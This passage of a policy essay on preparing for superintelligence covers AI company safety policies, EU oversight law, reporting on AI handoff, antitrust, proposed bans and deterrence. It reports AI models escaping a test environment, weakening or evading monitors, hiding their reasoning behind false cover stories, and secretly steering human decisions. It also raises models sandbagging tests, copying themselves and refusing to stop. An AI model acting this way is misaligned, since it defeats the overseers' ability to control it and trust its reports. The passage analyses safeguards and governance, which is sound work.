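The incidents of 2026 partly support OpenAI's position. During the summer, its models escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company whose website hosts AI models. Kahn (2026) reported in Fortune that OpenAI paused training for two weeks and tightened its security. OpenAI could learn from this failure without having predicted it exactly. But in October, OpenAI described recent cases in which agents had weakened its monitoring, so the first lessons had not covered everything.

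MIRI's best evidence concerns how abruptly AI can improve. Within a year, Go AI went from never winning a match against the weakest professionals to never losing one against the strongest. If hacking or persuasion improved that abruptly, a company that takes 21 months to respond would have learned little from the weaker systems before it had to handle the stronger ones.

Developers could estimate *t* by writing down the faults they expect before each new model, then counting the ones they failed to predict. The estimate would probably be too high, because a system that was waiting until it could win would hide the most important fault. Learning by doing therefore makes sense while operators can demonstrably stop a system, and so does demanding much stronger evidence before building one that they might not be able to stop. The plan would still need a trigger for demanding that evidence, set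 somewhere below the level at which operators might be unable to stop a system, and the two sides would disagree about how far below.

### Promises the companies kept and dropped

Many companies have already written triggers into their safety policies. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (December 2025) compared twelve of these policies. Nine had capability thresholds, nine had conditions for halting deployment, and eight for halting development. All twelve also provided for updating the policy, so a company can change a trigger as its models approach it.

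An early plan at OpenAI failed without any trigger being reached. In July 2023, the company created a Superalignment team to solve, within four years, the main technical problems of aligning superintelligence. It promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured up to that point. The team produced the weak-to-strong experiments, but both of its leaders resigned in May 2024, and OpenAI dissolved the team about ten months after creating it. One of the leaders, Jan Leike, wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". Fortune reported that the team never received the promised computing power. OpenAI had not published a schedule for providing it, so outsiders could not have seen the shortfall earlier.

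Anthropic kept its first policy for longer. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company had committed in 2023 to pause development and deployment if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before its models reached the next level of capability. In May 2025, it applied stricter safeguards to Claude Opus 4 because it could no longer rule out that the model would help people make biological weapons. This is a fair example of a trigger that worked under uncertainty. But Anthropic (2026) records that a week earlier, in what it called a minor revision, the company had narrowed the required security standard so that it no longer covered sophisticated insiders.

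In February 2026, Anthropic dropped its unilateral commitment to pause. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) attributes this to a collective action problem in which, if one developer paused while others continued, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the company would no longer be "tying [ourselves] to the mast". The argument is serious, but Anthropic had competitors in 2023 too, and a promise to pause is useful mainly when it is hard to keep. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* reports that many outsiders thought Anthropic had broken its word.

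The new policy commits Anthropic to delay in two cases. Anthropic will wait for a strong safety argument if it has a highly capable model and clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. It will also delay if all competitors that have such a model, or soon will, have strong safeguards and its own are worse. Neither commitment applies when a close rival has weak safeguards, which is the situation the company says it fears.

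The policy originally counted a model as highly capable if it could compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. METR estimated in October that progress at Anthropic had roughly doubled, which is close to this threshold, although METR measured against a later period. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) shows that the company had already updated the threshold by August. Outsiders therefore can't easily tell whether Anthropic is nearing its threshold or has moved it.

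Anthropic remains free to pause, and in November it did slow down. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei's announcement that the company had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which he said would give it time to improve security and alignment. Anthropic had also paused the general release of new frontier models until it improved its safeguards against misuse, according to *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (Johnson, 2026). Both measures put a company at a real disadvantage in a close race. But if task length doubles every four months, it grows by about 27% in six weeks. A delay that short could be enough time to build a better misuse filter, but not to carry out the 18-month response in the example.

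OpenAI's main policy, the Preparedness Framework, had its clearest test in September, when OpenAI's *Path to Astra* announced that Astra was the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level in cybersecurity and so needed stronger safeguards. OpenAI had responded before it was sure Astra had reached that level. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that the company was already expanding its monitoring in August, which required about 20% more computing. But it was also rewriting the framework just as a model approached the top threshold. This may have been sensible, since experience had exposed gaps, but a company that wanted to weaken its rules would also do it then.

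Later that month, OpenAI paused the training of its most advanced models and delayed GPT-6.1 Astra, which its head of safety systems said "didn't quite meet the bar". *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that the company said it would resume training only when it was confident of having additional safeguards. This condition for ending the pause includes no test that an outsider could check.

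Accounts differ on who at OpenAI now assesses these risks. The Financial Times reported in August that the company had disbanded its Preparedness team, which evaluated catastrophic risks, at the end of July. OpenAI replied, "We have not disbanded the Preparedness team," but the newspaper has not withdrawn its report. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) covers both accounts. Both sides agree that separate senior staff are responsible for areas such as biology and cybersecurity, and OpenAI says they all report to its head of safety. For anyone relying on OpenAI's plan, whether one person has the time and authority to combine the separate assessments matters more than the team's name.

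Companies have also met some of their goals. Anthropic planned to build an internal system by January 2027 that could find ways past its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as outside testers do. It finished the system in October 2026, according to its *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates*. Meeting that goal didn't require accepting any disadvantage against competitors. The record suggests treating a company's promise to stop as a sign of what it intends, and preparing in case it drops the promise when a rival is close behind.

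### Models that never leave the company

Most of these policies began with the risks of releasing a model. On 24 November, Mills (2026) reported in *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* that many employees no longer believe their companies' strongest internal models can be safely released. More than two dozen people familiar with the debates told her that the models had been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests, and that some hid their reasoning or wrote a false "cover story" for their monitors. Some insiders think the problem can be fixed, while others want the companies to stop training new models. Staff are also debating whether to keep future models for internal use only.

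The sources are anonymous and can't show how common these views are among thousands of employees. But neither company dismissed the concern. OpenAI said it had adopted new safety requirements that could slow releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", and that the company may slow down or hold back.

Anthropic is right about this, because internal models may have access to the company's code, its research and the training of their successors. In August, it described two unreleased models, one of which its staff used heavily. SC Media's *Anthropic details new AI model, raises risk assessment for internal system tampering* (2026) reports that the company also raised its risk rating from "very low" to "low" for models tampering with an organisation's systems or decisions.

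The companies' plans cover part of this case. Anthropic's February policy requires it to assess internal models that pose significantly more risk than its public ones, and to publish a discussion within 30 days of deciding that a model qualifies. OpenAI's framework, as METR quotes it, calls for safeguards against "Critical" capabilities even during development. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, adds separate measures for research, internal use and release.

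Anthropic's February policy has no rule for a model that never becomes safe enough to release. The company could go on using it, lock it away or delete it, and the chief executive and one other officer would normally decide. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI can't be built safely. He calls a general pause infeasible and undesirable, and prefers to slow down. His commitment to stop would be stronger if he named the evidence that would convince him, such as repeated failures to contain a model in tests.

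Internal-only models also weaken the case for gradual learning, since society can't adapt to systems it never sees. They also delay any trigger that depends on public information. If a government can test only released models, and these lag internal ones by six months, it has to lower its trigger in the earlier example from 53 hours to about 19.

### Plans that need no date

Some preparations are worth making whether superintelligence is two years away or twenty. In *What's the short timeline plan?* (2025), Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI testing organisation Apollo Research, asked what developers should do if AI could automate AI research by about 2027. His two minimum goals were that nobody can steal the most capable models and that the first AI to greatly speed up alignment research is not successfully scheming. His measures include better security, closer monitoring and keeping models'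 written reasoning faithful and readable. He chose them partly because they don't depend on a scientific breakthrough.

These measures are useful even if 2027 is the wrong year, but one of them, monitoring a model's reasoning, may already be failing. GPT-6 Astra could sometimes evade the monitors that read its reasoning, and Mills's sources describe the same problem in stronger models. A plan that relies on readable reasoning needs a trigger for changing course when the reasoning stops being readable.

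Planners can set such a trigger on the safeguard itself. Suppose a company has a separate team plant 200 acts of sabotage among its agents' work each week. If the monitors catch fewer than 95%, the company revokes the agents' permission to change important code within a day. Measurement and response together take eight days, during which task length grows by less than 10% even if it doubles every two months. The company hardly needs a forecast, because it measures whether the safeguard works now. The test has the same limits as planting errors for human reviewers.

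People can also prepare for a loss of control without knowing when it might happen. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents* (2025), from the policy institute RAND, divides this work into detection, escalation, and containment and mitigation. For example, if an AI agent copies itself to rented servers in three countries, someone must already know which cloud companies to call at night and have the legal power to make them act. Hospitals and power companies also need a way to run for some weeks without an AI system that officials have shut down.

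Britain's experience with pandemics shows how such preparation can go wrong. In 2016, officials rehearsed a severe influenza outbreak in Exercise Cygnus and concluded that the country's plans were inadequate for one. When Covid-19 arrived in 2020, they had not carried out many of the recommendations, and their plans were designed for influenza. An exercise for loss of control should therefore vary the cause, from a stolen model to an agent that refuses to stop, and someone should be required to report publicly on which of the weaknesses it exposed remain unfixed.

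## What rules fit each answer

Before a government requires rehearsals, reports or anything stronger, it has to decide what its rules are meant to prevent. If people can direct a superintelligence, the rules should make sure they do. If they can't, better supervision won't help, and the rules should stop anyone from building one. How well people can plan for superintelligence in advance mostly affects when the rules have to start and how much margin for error they need.

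| Can people direct it? | Can they foresee its arrival? | Aim of the rules | Suitable instruments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Allow it once operators have shown that their oversight works | Tested oversight, with duties that start on fixed dates |
| Yes | No | Allow it, but be ready to step in at short notice | Duties triggered by capability, standing emergency powers |
| No | Yes | Allow AI up to a known danger level and nothing beyond it | A ban with a precise limit, negotiated in the time available |
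| No | No | Stop well short of the danger, because nobody knows where it begins | Early limits on training and research, monitored worldwide |

If people can direct a superintelligence only for some years, they start in one of the first two rows and end in one of the last two. They also need to know how much they have already delegated. If a government chooses the wrong row, it can later lift an unnecessary ban, but it may be unable to impose one after somebody has built the system.

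### Making oversight real

The European Union's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, contains the best-known legal requirement for human oversight. Article 14 requires developers to design "high-risk" systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output, disregard or reverse it, and stop the system with a button or something similar. Another article requires organisations that use such systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

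The first of these duties were due to start in August 2026, but the EU postponed them to 2 December 2027 or 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system, as Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt note in *Regulating AI Agents* (2026). They add that most AI agents fall under the Act without necessarily being high-risk. Whether a system is high-risk depends on its purpose, and the listed purposes include education and the administration of justice. AI research isn't listed, although a superintelligence might well do that work first. The Act has separate rules for the most capable general-purpose models.

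Gardhouse and colleagues think the Act's oversight provisions are poorly suited to systems meant to work largely without people. They describe a Claude agent that ran a vending machine at the Wall Street Journal's headquarters, lost more than $1,000 and gave away a PlayStation. The agent made a long series of poor decisions, and someone checking them one at a time might have approved most of them.

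*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by the legal scholar Ben Green, examines 41 such policies and concludes that people can't do what most of them require. Requiring oversight can then make things worse, because an agency can defend a flawed system by pointing to its human supervisor, and blame the supervisor when the system fails. Green would require an agency to show, before it adopts an algorithm, that the algorithm suits the task and that evidence supports the proposed oversight. The public would then review the agency's justification.

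Article 14 is open to this criticism because it requires overseers to remain aware of automation bias but sets no minimum share of errors they have to catch. A developer could meet much of the requirement with a clear display, a training course and a stop button, even if nobody ever presses the button.

A testable standard would have to specify at least:

- which kinds of error the testers will plant, and what share may get past the people and AI monitors together
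- how quickly someone must stop a harmful action after it begins
- how many decisions one reviewer may handle in a day
- who runs the tests, and which permissions the system loses if its overseers fail.

The first item determines how much work the standard requires. To show with 95% confidence that reviewers miss fewer than 1% of errors, they would have to catch 299 planted errors in a row. That is manageable for ordinary mistakes but hard for elaborate sabotage, since someone must invent 299 convincing cases. Regulators use such tests elsewhere. American airport screeners see fictitious weapons projected onto their X-ray displays, and clinical laboratories have to analyse samples whose contents the testers already know. Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) give both examples in *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, and warn that the results probably overstate reviewers' accuracy because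 reviewers behave differently when they suspect a test.

### Reporting what companies have handed over

Pistillo and his colleagues work at Apollo Research, which has argued since 2025 that governments should look inside AI companies. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) expected companies to use their most advanced systems internally first, and found that such use appeared to be ungoverned. According to Apollo Research, a company that keeps a system internal can automate research talent, its scarcest resource, out of sight of competitors and regulators.

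The 2026 report distinguishes three kinds of "handoff" from companies to AI agents: doing research work, reviewing it, and making decisions about it. The handoff of research work is far advanced. By August 2026, agents led 26% of Anthropic's AI research and development, up from less than 1% in February. "Led" means that the agents completed most of a task from a general request while people supervised and approved the output. Companies are also handing over review. Anthropic's monitors flag about 100,000 transcripts a week, and people read about 50 of them. Decision-making has changed the least so far.

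Pistillo and colleagues want a US government body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to write a common reporting standard quickly. Companies would report the share of planted flaws that both monitors and people miss, and how long people take to fix a problem. In one OpenAI incident, a monitor flagged an agent's behaviour within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing it three minutes later, but the run continued for another two and a half hours. A sudden rise in flags could cause much longer delays. If an incident produced 5,000 flags, a team that reads 50 a week would need nearly two years to review them.

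Companies would also report how autonomously agents perform each type of research task, and whether agents lead every task in any single line of research. An average isn't enough, because 26% could mean that agents lead about a quarter of the tasks in every project, or that they run about a quarter of the projects from start to finish. The second is much more worrying, because a fault could pass through a whole project without a person making any of the intermediate choices. For the same reason, the standard would cover how much computing power agents can use without asking.

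The last group of measures concerns decisions that a company reserves for people, such as starting a large training run or weakening the monitoring of agents. Companies would list these decisions and describe every case in which an agent made one anyway. They would also test whether people reject flawed proposals. In a trial the report cites, in 86% of cases people chose the option that their AI agent had been secretly assigned to favour.

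These reports would improve on the present situation, in which each company chooses what to publish and which units to use. Even METR's October assessment of Anthropic, the most extensive independent one so far, did not include a planned check on how much computing power the company gave to safety. But the proposal sets no limits, so a company could report that agents make all its decisions and carry on as before. Apollo also sells software for monitoring AI agents, as *Apollo Update May 2026* explains, so it has a commercial interest in such rules. That is a good reason for a public body to write the standard, but it does not mean the measures are wrong.

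In September 2026, companies voluntarily committed to giving outside evaluators employee-like access to training, testing and deployment, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026). In November, Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced that six Apollo staff would work inside OpenAI for four months. They may publicly explain the conditions and limits of their work, which would let readers see what OpenAI had withheld from the evaluators. A government could make this access compulsory, so that it didn't depend on whether the company liked the results.

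### Antitrust law and a joint slowdown

Company leaders presented these evaluators as a first step towards "pacing the frontier", or slowing AI development so that safety work can keep up. Many of their staff want this too. In July, 1,386 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement with that title. Mowshowitz quotes Ruxandra Teslo's impression that some people who build AI want an external force to stop them, because they feel they can't stop on their own.

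The companies can't simply agree among themselves to slow down. American antitrust law generally forbids competitors from agreeing to restrict production, and a safety motive is an unreliable defence. In 1978, the Supreme Court rejected an engineering association's argument that its ban on competitive bidding protected the public from unsafe buildings.

In September 2026, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. They alleged that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting a slowdown in AI development, the Associated Press reported in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI slowdown*. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow waiver to allow safety talks, while Altman had said safety work need not wait for one. In November, most of the antitrust experts the US Chamber of Commerce consulted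 for *AI & Antitrust* opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

Altman is right about a good deal of safety work. A company can pause on its own, and competitors can usually lobby together for a law without breaking antitrust rules. But Amodei has the better case on agreements about when everyone will resume training, because antitrust law is meant to prevent that kind of agreement. Opponents of an exemption can reasonably fear that companies would use safety as an excuse to keep out new competitors. A law that set the same limits for everyone would avoid most of these problems, because companies could follow it without making an agreement. The antitrust problem is therefore a stronger argument for legislation than against slowing down.

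### Forbidding superintelligence

If people can't direct a superintelligence, slowing down only postpones the failure. In October 2025, the Future of Life Institute published a statement calling for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that developers would do so safely and keep the system under control, and until the public strongly supported the project. Tens of thousands of people signed the statement. The first condition is close to the direction assumption, with scientists as the judges. The second would still apply if scientists were satisfied, so it partly answers Teslo's question about when humanity would have consented. The statement doesn't specify how to measure either condition.

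In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues on MIRI's technical governance team describe what such a prohibition might involve. They presented the paper at the 2026 conference of the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI. Under their proposal, the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts how much computation anyone may use to train a model. Training with more than 10²⁴ operations would be illegal, training with between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and training with fewer would be unrestricted.

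To enforce this, governments would find the world's AI chips, track new ones, and send inspectors to the data centres that hold them. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100 chips, worth about $500,000 in 2025, outside a monitored site. People could still use existing models, and specialised AI such as self-driving cars would be exempt.

The coalition would also restrict research into better training methods, which is the most controversial part of the proposal. Scher and colleagues dislike this restriction but think the limit on computation would fail without it. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given level of ability falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that now needs 100 times the legal limit would fit under it in a little over four years. A single idea can also speed this up. The transformer, the design behind today's language models,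 saved about as much computation as two years of typical progress.

The coalition would lift the restrictions when conditions were no longer catastrophically dangerous. That might mean a research field with years of success at solving alignment problems, agreement that its methods work, and a single, globally monitored project to build the first superintelligence.

US Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced a national version, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, in September 2026. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence, pause advanced AI development until a new federal department had written safety rules, and commit the United States to seeking a worldwide ban. People who broke the law could go to prison for up to 20 years, and companies would face what the sponsors call the "corporate death penalty". Several employees of AI companies endorsed the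 bill, but it is unlikely to pass Congress, as Cappelletti reported in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026).

The bill's summary defines a system as superintelligent if it can match or exceed human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks", or if someone could easily modify it to do so. This standard is far lower than the usual meaning of superintelligence, and some current models arguably meet it. Reason's *Bernie Sanders’ ‘superintelligence’ ban would criminalize today’s AI* (2026) objects that, by the sponsors' own account, AI already in use has the traits the bill would ban. The summary's alternative definition, a system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity, is closer to what people fear, but nobody can safely test for it. A limit on computation is much easier to apply but much cruder. Training DeepSeek-R1,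 a model released in January 2025, took about four times the proposed maximum, so the limit would forbid many harmless models, and it might still permit a dangerous one that used a cleverer method.

**Enforcement.** A ban in one country wouldn't stop development in others. Scher and colleagues estimate that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months. An American–Chinese agreement without global enforcement might last a couple of years before the next country caught up. Inspectors could probably find a large data centre, since thousands of chips use a lot of electricity, but enforcing a ban on research would require watching people. Critics worry that governments would abuse such powers. Scher and colleagues reply that a superintelligence built on the present course might leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful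 technology in existence. The comparison is fair, but the surveillance could still do harm.

The agreement may also be harder to enforce now than when the team designed it. The team wanted a halt before anyone trained AI that could substantially automate AI research, because after that inspectors would have to control how people run existing models as well as how they train new ones. Anthropic's agents were leading a quarter of its research by August 2026, so a halt today would probably need these more invasive controls.

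**Lost benefits.** A ban would delay any benefits of superintelligence, including cures for people who are ill now. Suppose superintelligence would make every year twice as good as a year today, building it now has a 10% chance of killing everyone, and waiting 20 years would cut that risk to 1%. If a year today is worth 1, the next 40 years are worth 0.9 × 40 × 2 = 72 if people build now and 20 + 0.99 × 20 × 2 = 59.6 if they wait. Over 200 years, building now is worth 360 and waiting about 376. The totals are equal at about 109 years, so people who care mainly about those alive today could reasonably oppose a ban that others support for the sake of later generations.

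That calculation assumes that people can probably direct the system. If the risk of building now is above about 25%, waiting is better even over 40 years. So the objection is strong against a ban on superintelligence as a precaution, but weak against a ban based on good evidence that nobody could direct it.

### Rules for an unknown date

A rule that starts on a fixed date gives companies time to prepare, and nobody can dispute whether the date has arrived. It works badly when the technology advances faster or slower than expected. The EU postponed its first duties for high-risk AI by 16 months. If the length of tasks that AI agents can do doubles every four months, it will grow 16-fold during that delay.

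Rules triggered by capability adjust to the pace of progress, as the companies' own policies are meant to. But they depend on tests, and a company may prefer not to find that it has crossed a threshold. A model could also do badly on the tests on purpose. Limits on computation avoid both problems because inspectors can apply them before training begins, but they go out of date as methods improve. A legislature could make a duty start at a given capability or on a given date, whichever comes first, so that the duty would still take effect if the tests failed.

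A ban needs a bigger margin of time than an oversight duty. If an oversight rule starts three months late, a company supervises its system badly for that period, but with the same delay to a ban, the system may already exist.

Legislatures also work slowly. The EU's AI Act took more than three years to go from proposal to law, and its first high-risk duties will start more than six and a half years after the proposal. A government that expects surprises therefore needs powers it can use without passing a new law. American lawmakers introduced two bills of this kind on 23 July 2026, after OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face. The AI Kill Switch Act would let the Department of Homeland Security order the shutdown of AI systems deemed capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. The FRONTIER Act would give the Secretary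 of Commerce emergency authority. It would also require independent audits and incident reports, with duties that depend on the developer's size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026).

The second design is better in one respect, because an official with a kill switch but no reports is like Wiener's patient, whose muscles work but send back no information. Apollo Research suggests adding a slower power, under which an agency investigates incidents and can require fixes. If someone got past a model's safeguards to work on a biological weapon, investigators could demand access to the system, find out how it happened, and make the developer repair its filters.

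Emergency powers are easy to abuse, for instance against a company that has annoyed the president. A legislature could make each order expire after two weeks unless a court extends it. The powers should also cover models that a company uses only internally. But an order can stop only what the company can stop, so closing one data centre won't be enough if a system has copied itself elsewhere.

### Deterrence between states

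*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks (director of the Center for AI Safety), Eric Schmidt (former chief executive of Google) and Alexandr Wang, proposes a strategy that needs no treaty. They argue that a state would sabotage a rival's bid for AI dominance, first with cyberattacks and if necessary by bombing data centres, and that knowing this should deter every major power from trying. They call this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear age's mutual assured destruction, and think the great powers are already in it. To keep it stable, states would make clear what would provoke sabotage and build data centres away from cities.

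The strategy doesn't depend on whether operators can direct a superintelligence. If the rival can direct its system, it may dominate everyone else, and if it can't, the system may harm everyone, so other states have a reason to act either way. But leaders who are confident that they can both direct the system and hide it may think the prize is worth the risk.

Deterrence by sabotage depends much more on foresight than nuclear deterrence does. A nuclear state threatens to retaliate after an attack, and an attack is hard to miss. Sabotage has to come before the rival succeeds, so a state must recognise the dangerous project, decide that it has gone too far, and disable it in time. Suppose that takes three months. If the final stage of development takes six months, deterrence can work. If AI research speeds up threefold, that stage takes two months and the sabotage comes too late. The state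 may also get little warning, since the decisive advance could be a better training method run on computers that the rival already uses for something else.

False alarms are also dangerous. A government that bombed an ordinary data centre by mistake could start a war. Scher and colleagues' agreement would ultimately rely on similar threats, since it allows measures beyond sanctions against a country that breaks the rules. But its inspectors could visit a suspicious data centre before anyone attacked it.
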